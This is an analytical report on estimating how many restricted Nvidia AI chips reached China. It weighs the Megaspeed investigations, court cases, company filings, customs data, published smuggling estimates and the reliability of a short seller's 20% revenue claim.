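Many of Megaspeed's servers seem to have stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia and served Chinese customers from there. The Wall Street Journal reported that only some went on to a Shanghai company, Century Litong, in violation of US export controls. China's company register supports a business link between Megaspeed and Century Litong. Century Longteng, a joint venture that Alice Huang and her husband set up in 2021, was a major shareholder in Century Litong until 2024, but the shareholding doesn't show that any servers reached Century Litong.

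Culper's use of registers to find a successor to Megaspeed is less convincing. A Malaysian company called Novagate Cloud registered on 11 April 2025, two days after the US government privately told Nvidia about the H20 requirement. Culper calls this the announcement of new US restrictions, but the public did not learn of the requirement until the following week, so the date is suspicious only if Novagate's founders had inside information. Culper's stronger evidence of a connection is that a Novagate director shared an address with Megaspeed's head office and that the two companies had nearly identical websites.

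### Investigations and Megaspeed's planned count of its chips

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce officials and Singapore police inspected the company together in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026 that the authorities had not established any export violation. Singapore has not published any findings, and its own investigation was still open in late November.

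On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three related companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send them American technology now needs a licence and will probably not get one. In the rule, the government cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not claim that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied diverting chips.

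Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. In November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The law firm's census could resolve much of the uncertainty if the firm finds each server, checks that it works, matches its serial number to the supplier's records and compares the total with the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed imported. Counting machines in photographs, or only at sites that Megaspeed chose, would provide much weaker evidence. Megaspeed is paying for the work, so outsiders will want to see the method as well as the result.

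Nvidia's own checks on Megaspeed's hardware show how easily a count can go wrong. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

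Bloomberg also found that the number Nvidia gave officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through server makers was 50,000 too low. Nvidia either did not know or did not report how many of its chips one of its own cloud partners had bought. The gap does not mean that 50,000 chips went to China.

### The Singapore fraud case

In Singapore's best-known criminal case over Nvidia servers, which does not name Megaspeed, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025: Li Ming, a Chinese national, and the Singaporeans Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie. Prosecutors allege that Li told an American supplier that servers were for his Singapore company, when they went to Malaysia and then to a third destination that prosecutors have not identified.

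According to Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, quoted in Fortune (2025), the police investigation began with an anonymous tip rather than a request from another government, and the case does not depend on US export controls. The alleged victim is the supplier, so prosecutors can win by proving that the defendants lied about who would use the servers, without showing that any servers reached China. A conviction would therefore be strong evidence of deception but would not establish where the servers went.

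By May 2025 all three men were out on bail, set at S$1 million for Li and S$800,000 for each of the others (Alkhatib, 2025, *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*). Prosecutors have since accused Wei of using more than S$38 million (about US$30 million) of criminal proceeds to buy a house in 2024 (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Wei had been chief executive of A-Speed Infotech and two Aperia companies. In late November 2026 the case was still in progress and Li was still on bail.

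Li is the reported link to Megaspeed. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources say he took part in Megaspeed's major decisions and had worked with Alice Huang and her husband for several years. His lawyers declined to comment. If the sources are right, Singapore's register gave a very incomplete picture of who ran the company. The charges concern other companies, so they are not direct evidence about the servers that Megaspeed imported.

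### Listed suppliers and buyers

Listed companies publish more than Megaspeed does, but not always the details relevant to AI chips reaching China. NationGate, a Malaysian manufacturer, assembles servers with Nvidia chips. Inspur Electronic Information, listed in Shenzhen, makes servers and owns Aivres. Shannon Semiconductor, also listed in Shenzhen, distributes SK Hynix memory. In September 2023, Lotus, a Chinese MSG maker, announced an order for Nvidia servers.

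| Company | Line or announcement | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NationGate | 2024 revenue of 5.3 billion ringgit, up 720% | Very fast growth in server assembly | Where the servers run |
| Inspur | 2024 revenue of 114.8 billion yuan, up 74% | Strong demand for its servers, including those from Aivres | How many contain Nvidia chips |
| Inspur | Inventory of about 40 billion yuan at the end of 2024, roughly double a year earlier | A large stock of parts and servers | Whether the stock is in China, and how much is for AI |
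| Shannon | 2024 revenue of 24.3 billion yuan, up 115% | More spending on memory by its customers | How much was HBM |
| Lotus | Order for 330 servers at a total of 693 million yuan | The chip model, quantity, price and supplier | Whether the servers arrived |

Fortune (2025) attributes NationGate's growth largely to its data computing business. The increase of about 4.7 billion ringgit (roughly $1 billion) indicates that many servers were passing through Malaysia. However, assembly there is not evidence that the servers were diverted, or even that they were used in Malaysia.

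Inspur is listed in China, but its accounts are relevant to Megaspeed because they cover the whole group, so a server that Aivres sells to Speedmatrix adds to Inspur's overseas revenue. If Aivres supplied all $1.9 billion of the servers that Speedmatrix added in 2024, those sales would equal about 12% of Inspur's revenue that year. Chinese listed companies report how much their five largest customers bought, usually without naming them, so Inspur's annual report should show a customer of that size, perhaps only as "Customer B".

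This money would have reached a Chinese company even though the servers went to Malaysia. Inspur's inventory is equally ambiguous, because in 2024 the company could legally buy H20 chips for servers in China, and its stock would also include ordinary processors, memory and machines waiting for delivery.

Sales to Aivres could also affect Nvidia's table of revenue by country. Maher assumes that Nvidia counts these sales as American because Aivres has its head office in California. If Nvidia instead classifies them by the location of Aivres's ultimate parent, chips for Malaysia could explain part of Nvidia's large revenue from Chinese companies.

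Shannon's accounts might include some of the HBM sales that SK Hynix doesn't publish. Shannon told investors in 2023 that it was authorised to distribute HBM, but that any sales would depend on customers' demand. Its revenue doubled in 2024 while its profit fell by about 30%. Distributors earn so little on each sale that selling expensive memory can greatly increase their revenue while adding little profit. As with SK Hynix's own Chinese revenue, higher prices for ordinary memory could explain much of the growth.

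Lotus's announcement gave the most useful detail of the four, naming Nvidia's H800 and a price of 2.1 million yuan per server. At the usual eight chips each, 330 servers would contain 2,640 accelerators, all physically in China. But Lotus signed the contract less than four weeks before the US government stopped H800 shipments, so the supplier could deliver only what was already in China or on its way.

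Lotus's later accounts are therefore a better guide than the announced order to how many chips arrived. If Lotus paid in advance, its prepayments would rise first, then fall as the servers arrived and were recorded as fixed assets. If the supplier could not deliver, the accounts would show a refund instead of new servers.

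## Turning revenue into an estimate of chips in China

Lotus announced how many servers it had ordered, but most companies publish only amounts of money. Anyone who wants to know how many chips reached China has to calculate the number, usually in five steps:

1. Take the revenue for the relevant customers and period.
2. Remove other products, such as gaming cards and networking equipment.
3. Divide by the average price of a chip.
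4. Convert the chips to a common unit of computing power.
5. Multiply by the share that probably reached China.

The first three steps work fairly well for Nvidia's worldwide sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts with Nvidia's data centre revenue, which was $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Subtracting networking leaves $102.3 billion, nearly all of it from chips and the servers around them. The paper then divides each quarter's revenue by estimated prices. This gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding chips made for China. Jensen Huang has put the totals at 4 million and 3 million. By his figures, the estimates were about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

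Nobody has published a total that would provide a similar check on the fifth step.

### The H20 sales of April 2025

Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the licence requirement is an unusually good starting point because it already excludes most other products. For 2025, You et al. use a price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, and Reuters (2025) gave $10,000 to $12,000.

Estimates usually count different chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations with an H100's. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. The 70% in the table is an invented low value that allows for H20s that were still in factories abroad when the requirement began or that buyers installed in other countries.

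| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Price per chip | $13,000 | $10,000 |
| Chips sold | 354,000 | 460,000 |
| H100e sold, at 0.15 per chip | 53,000 | 69,000 |
| Share that reached China | 70% | 100% |
| H100e in China | 37,000 | 69,000 |

Changing the price from $13,000 to $10,000 raises the answer by 30%. Changing the share from 70% to 100% raises it by 43%.

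The choice of unit affects the estimate far more than either. An H20 can move about 4.0 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Measured by memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, each H20 is worth about 1.2 H100s. The same sales would then equal 420,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, eight times as many as with the 8-bit unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses the 8-bit unit, but cautions against relying on calculation speed alone.

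When a revenue line isn't specific to China, the estimate depends most on the share assumed to have reached China. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore in fiscal 2025. If compute's share of that was the same as its share of Nvidia's total revenue, Singapore's compute billings were $18.6 billion. That would buy about 660,000 chips at $28,200 each, the middle price You and colleagues use for Hopper chips in 2024. The estimate for China is then about 6,600 chips if 1% of them went on to China, or 330,000 if half did. Using any price in their full range, $25,000 to $32,000, changes the estimate by less than a third.

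### Three sales of the same chip

Adding up revenue from several companies can count the same chip two or three times. Suppose Nvidia sells eight H100s to a server maker for $195,000 in March. The server maker sells the finished machine to a reseller for $270,000 in June, and the reseller sells it to a company in Shenzhen for $405,000 in September. The first two prices are 2023 estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The third assumes a 50% markup, the low end of the range in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

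The three sales add up to $870,000. Dividing that by Nvidia's price per chip gives about 36 chips, although there are only eight. Dividing one company's revenue by another company's price also gives the wrong count. The server maker's $270,000 divided by Nvidia's price gives 11 chips, and the reseller's $405,000 gives 17.

In real cases, too, the dollar value of the same chips depends on which price is used. Epoch AI lists one broker's roughly 2,000 chips at about $50 million at the server maker's price and $103 million at resale, and a reporter could put either figure in a headline.

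The prices also affect estimates of the best-documented cases. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case into about 80,000 chips, which implies about $31,000 per chip. But You et al. found public prices of around $35,000 per chip for complete H100 servers, and half of the chips in Epoch AI's count are B200s, which are more expensive. At an average of $40,000 per chip, the servers would contain about 62,500 chips.

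Figures from different investigations can also overlap. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion of chips were smuggled into China in roughly the three months after the H20 requirement, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of Supermicro servers went there in the first weeks of the same period. The newspaper often mentioned Supermicro machines, so some servers may be in both figures.

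### Published estimates of smuggled chips

The best-known estimates don't start from revenue. One comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, taking both figures from press investigations. Their median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips.

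| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate, chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. The listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing matched those averages, the total would be 98,400 chips. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings may be fake, and several sellers could be advertising the same stock. But the largest deals probably never appear on such sites.

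Epoch AI makes two separate estimates and combines them. One follows the CNAS method of counting sellers. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these ranges gives a total of anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, give 118,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises this middle estimate to 144,000.

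Epoch AI's other estimate starts with alleged cases of diversion, which together involve about 157,000 chips, equal in computing power to 282,000 H100s. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that computing power. The Megaspeed entry consists of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's inspectors at first could not find, so it is much weaker evidence than an indictment.

Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China, and between half and all of the Supermicro servers. With the middle of each range and a further 20% deduction for inaccurate reports, about 153,000 H100e remain. The total then depends on how much smuggling investigators and journalists detect:

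| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

This simplified calculation comes close to Epoch AI's own range for diversion, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. Most of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI's middle value of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

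Combining the two sides gives Epoch AI's main result of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is higher than the low end of either side on its own (180,000 and 230,000). Epoch AI acknowledges that its way of averaging narrows the range and raises the median. That would be reasonable if the two sides were independent, but they share several cases and rely on some of the same press investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

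The published estimates are also not fully independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence that they are accurate. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, started from the CNAS figure to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method.

Smuggling looks much larger relative to legal sales when measured in H100e instead of revenue. By Epoch AI's count, China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 license requirement, but those chips provided only about 220,000 H100e. Epoch's middle estimate for smuggled chips is three times as many H100e.

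These estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) also counts chips that Chinese companies use over a network and concludes that the two groups together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Newer estimates from trade and purchasing records

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers at $40,000 per chip, it would represent 80,000 chips, or about 17% of Epoch AI's middle estimate for those two years.

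C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips it could find in documents (C4ADS, 2026). It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip H100 server. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months.

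These figures are far smaller than the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates, as expected, because they come only from records that name the chip. C4ADS considers its own count almost certainly too low.

| Estimate | Company filings | Customs data | Court cases | Interviews and press reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Background only | Little or none | Slight | Very heavy |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Little or none | Slight, through Megaspeed's imports | Heavy | Heavy |
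| Juniewicz | None | Very heavy | None | None |
| C4ADS | Ownership records only | Heavy, with purchasing records | None | Slight |

When Grunewald and Fist do use a filing, they misread it. They write that Nvidia's "exports to Singapore" made up 18% of its revenue in 2024 and infer that a reasonable share of those chips was going to China. The 18% was Singapore's share of revenue by billing location, and Nvidia had said four months earlier that less than 2% of revenue came from shipments there. The mistake weakens one of their supporting arguments but doesn't affect their estimate of 140,000 chips, which is based on the press reports.

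Filings are much better for counting legal sales. On 11 November 2026, Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences. About three weeks later, Nvidia disclosed $2.4 billion of Hopper shipments for one quarter, or roughly 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Grunewald's estimate was therefore probably much too low, unless many of those chips were H20s or went to Hong Kong.

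### Culper Research's 20% claim

Culper Research, the short seller that examined Megaspeed's accounts, said in the same report of 13 May 2026 that it believed China still drove "over 20%" of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026, through both illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

The claim therefore covers both smuggled chips and chips that may have stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia and served Chinese customers legally. Some accounts leave out the second group. For example, *A Short Seller Says China Drove “Over 20%” of Nvidia’s Compute Sales* (Estrada, 2026) summarises the claim as one about revenue from diverted chips.

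Nvidia's compute revenue was $111.0 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, or 75% of its total. At the same share of full-year revenue, it would have been about $162 billion, and 20% of that is $32 billion. Nvidia's H20 sales early in the year account for less than $5 billion of this, leaving about $28 billion unexplained.

Smuggling could explain part of it. Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, which would be worth $9.8 billion at $35,000 each. Even the top of its range, 751,000 chips, would be worth only $26 billion. If the middle estimate is right, another $18 billion would have to come from chips that Chinese companies used abroad. That is almost four times the $4.6 billion of goods that Speedmatrix imported from December 2024 through January 2026, according to Culper.

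Several buyers of that size may exist. Culper cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Aivres would supply $2.5 billion of Blackwell chips to a Malaysian company, which would lease them to ByteDance. But reaching the total would take many such deals, all within fiscal 2026. The 20% claim could be true, but the public evidence supports a much smaller figure.

Culper's use of company filings is more reliable. Its figures for Megaspeed's deposits and Apex's prepayments come from documents anyone can check, and the internal records that Reuters later reviewed support the connection to Alibaba. The claim that Megaspeed installed dummy servers in a data centre and diverted the real ones is weaker, because it comes from an anonymous source. Culper also describes the Chinese state's one-third stake in Aivres as "just under" the 50% level at which restrictions apply, although one-third is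 well under it.

Culper stood to gain from a fall in Nvidia's share price, and its disclaimer says it is likely to trade the shares immediately after publication, so it could have made money even if the 20% figure later proved wrong. That is a reason to check the figure, but it doesn't make the figure false, and Nvidia has a much larger financial interest in disputing it.

Nvidia's closest numerical answer is that Hopper shipments to China were less than 1% of data centre revenue. Estrada points out that both claims can be true, because a chip sold in Southeast Asia and later moved to China would not count as a shipment to China. The two claims also cover different periods, fiscal 2026 and the quarter to July 2026, and Nvidia's figure leaves out the newer Blackwell chips, which smugglers prefer.

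Culper also disputed Nvidia's statements that its Chinese business had fallen to "zero". That claim was misleading if it meant all revenue, because companies based in China still bought $3.0 billion of Nvidia products in the quarter to October 2025. But it was roughly right for declared accelerator sales to China that quarter.

*Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Culper's bet paid off six months later, but that success isn't evidence for the 20%. *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties* (CBS News) credits Culper's report with foreshadowing the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's shares rose by about 30% during the day when it reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, according to *Does Culper Research's Christian Lamarco Have a Penchant for International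 Intrigue?* (Institutional Investor). Neither the fall that made the bet pay off nor this rise would have required new information about chip sales to China.

### Senator Warren's letter

The 20% claim reached Congress within three weeks. On 1 June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and the chair of its board's audit committee, Brooke Seawell. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published the letter, which only Warren signed.

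Warren quoted Culper's sentence in full, including the part about intermediaries, and identified it as a short seller's allegation. She cited it alongside criminal cases to challenge Huang's public statements that there was no evidence of chip diversion and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero.

The criminal cases are much stronger evidence than Culper's estimate, but they involve much smaller sums. Warren cited $160 million of H100s and H200s that defendants had exported or tried to export, and the $510 million of Supermicro servers. These total $670 million, about 2% of the $32 billion that Culper's claim implies. The cases contradict the claim of "no evidence", but they don't support the 20%.

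In the letter, Warren nevertheless asks whether the audit committee agrees that diversion "totaling billions of dollars" is a material risk to Nvidia. The total may well be in the billions, as the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates suggest, but the amounts she cites from prosecutors add up to less than $1 billion.

She also asked whether the committee had reviewed Nvidia's export compliance after the Supermicro indictment, whether it had commissioned an independent evaluation, and what records it had received to support the "no evidence" statements. She didn't ask for sales by delivery country or for the number of chips Nvidia could no longer locate, which would have been more useful for testing Culper's claim.

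### Whether Nvidia's accounts could reveal the smuggling

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 covers almost the same months as calendar 2024, so its revenue of $130.5 billion can be compared directly with the CNAS estimate. The values below are based on $28,200 per chip, which makes them slightly too high because some of the smuggled chips were probably older, cheaper A100s.

| Chips smuggled in 2024 | Value at Nvidia's prices | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
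|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.6 billion | 0.4% |
| 140,000 | $3.9 billion | 3.0% |
| 800,000 | $22.6 billion | 17.3% |

The middle estimate is about $1 billion a quarter, which would have been easy to miss because Nvidia's revenue grew by almost $70 billion that year.

Even a larger company-wide total would not have been evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia could not make enough accelerators to meet demand in 2024. If smugglers had bought none of those 140,000 chips, other customers would probably have bought them at the same price, leaving Nvidia's revenue unchanged.

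The country table would not clearly show smuggled chips either. The line for China would leave out chips that smugglers bought through companies elsewhere. The Singapore line could have included some of them, but it often changed by more than $1 billion in a quarter, so an extra $1 billion would not have stood out.

The disclosure of large customers could not have helped either, since the threshold was $13 billion. Inventory figures leave out chips that Nvidia has already sold. Nvidia's statement that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue rules out that all $3.9 billion of the chips went there directly from Nvidia, but not that they went through a server maker, which is the more common route.

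Even at the top of the range, $22.6 billion, the chips could have been spread across purchases by American and Taiwanese server makers. Supermicro's Thai sales attracted attention because the company is much smaller and reports where it delivers.

### What customs records would add

Customs records cover goods that cross a border, so they track chips reaching China more directly than any revenue table does. Buyers in China also have less reason to hide their imports than sellers abroad do, because selling these chips is legal in China. This could explain why China recorded so many more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded leaving for China.

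But such gaps can have innocent causes, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. If a Malaysian factory sends ordinary servers to Hong Kong and a trader takes them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia will record an export to Hong Kong and China may record an import from Malaysia. The $3.2 billion gap is therefore good evidence of unrecorded or indirect trade, but weaker evidence that all of that trade was in restricted chips.

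Customs codes are also too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a trade data site. Smugglers lie on the forms as well. Some told reporters that they had labelled shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist.

A large increase in trade is no easier to interpret than a large increase in revenue. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. Smuggling could explain the increase, as the article suggested, but so could Malaysia's data centre construction and the rush by buyers everywhere to get chips ahead of the planned worldwide licensing system.

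Customs data are much more useful when they name the buyer and the product, as the Malaysian records in Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed did. An investigator who knows the buyer's name can ask to see the machines.

### What serial-number audits would add

An audit could replace the most uncertain number in the calculation, the share of chips that went to China, with a measurement. It would not have to cover every chip. If inspectors chose servers at random from the makers' sales records and tried to find each one, the necessary sample would be:

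Sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected share of missing servers, e is the acceptable error, and 1.96 is the standard value for 95% confidence. If 3% are missing and the acceptable error is one percentage point, inspectors need to look for about 1,120 servers. Their estimate would usually fall between 2% and 4%, a far narrower range than that of any published estimate.

Honest answers about each machine are hard to get, because server makers would have to share their records, resellers would have to name their customers, and inspectors would have to reach sites in dozens of countries. A missing server might also be in storage, under repair or in a third country, so the share of sampled servers that are missing would be an upper limit on the share diverted to China.

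Smugglers have also cheated inspections by copying the serial numbers of smuggled servers onto other machines, according to an investigation cited in Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House of Representatives' science committee. Inspectors therefore need to switch the servers on and check the chips inside. Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let owners prove remotely that their chips are not in China, which would be cheaper than repeated visits.

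Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed is the closest public example of a large audit. Inspectors first found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Jensen Huang made the stronger claim that the company had "counted every one", according to Grunewald. If Epoch AI set the Megaspeed entry to zero, the total for its list of alleged diversions would fall by 39%, measured in H100e.

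Even a perfect audit would show only where the chips are. To find out how many of the servers in Malaysia are used by Chinese companies, inspectors would also need the cloud companies' customer records.
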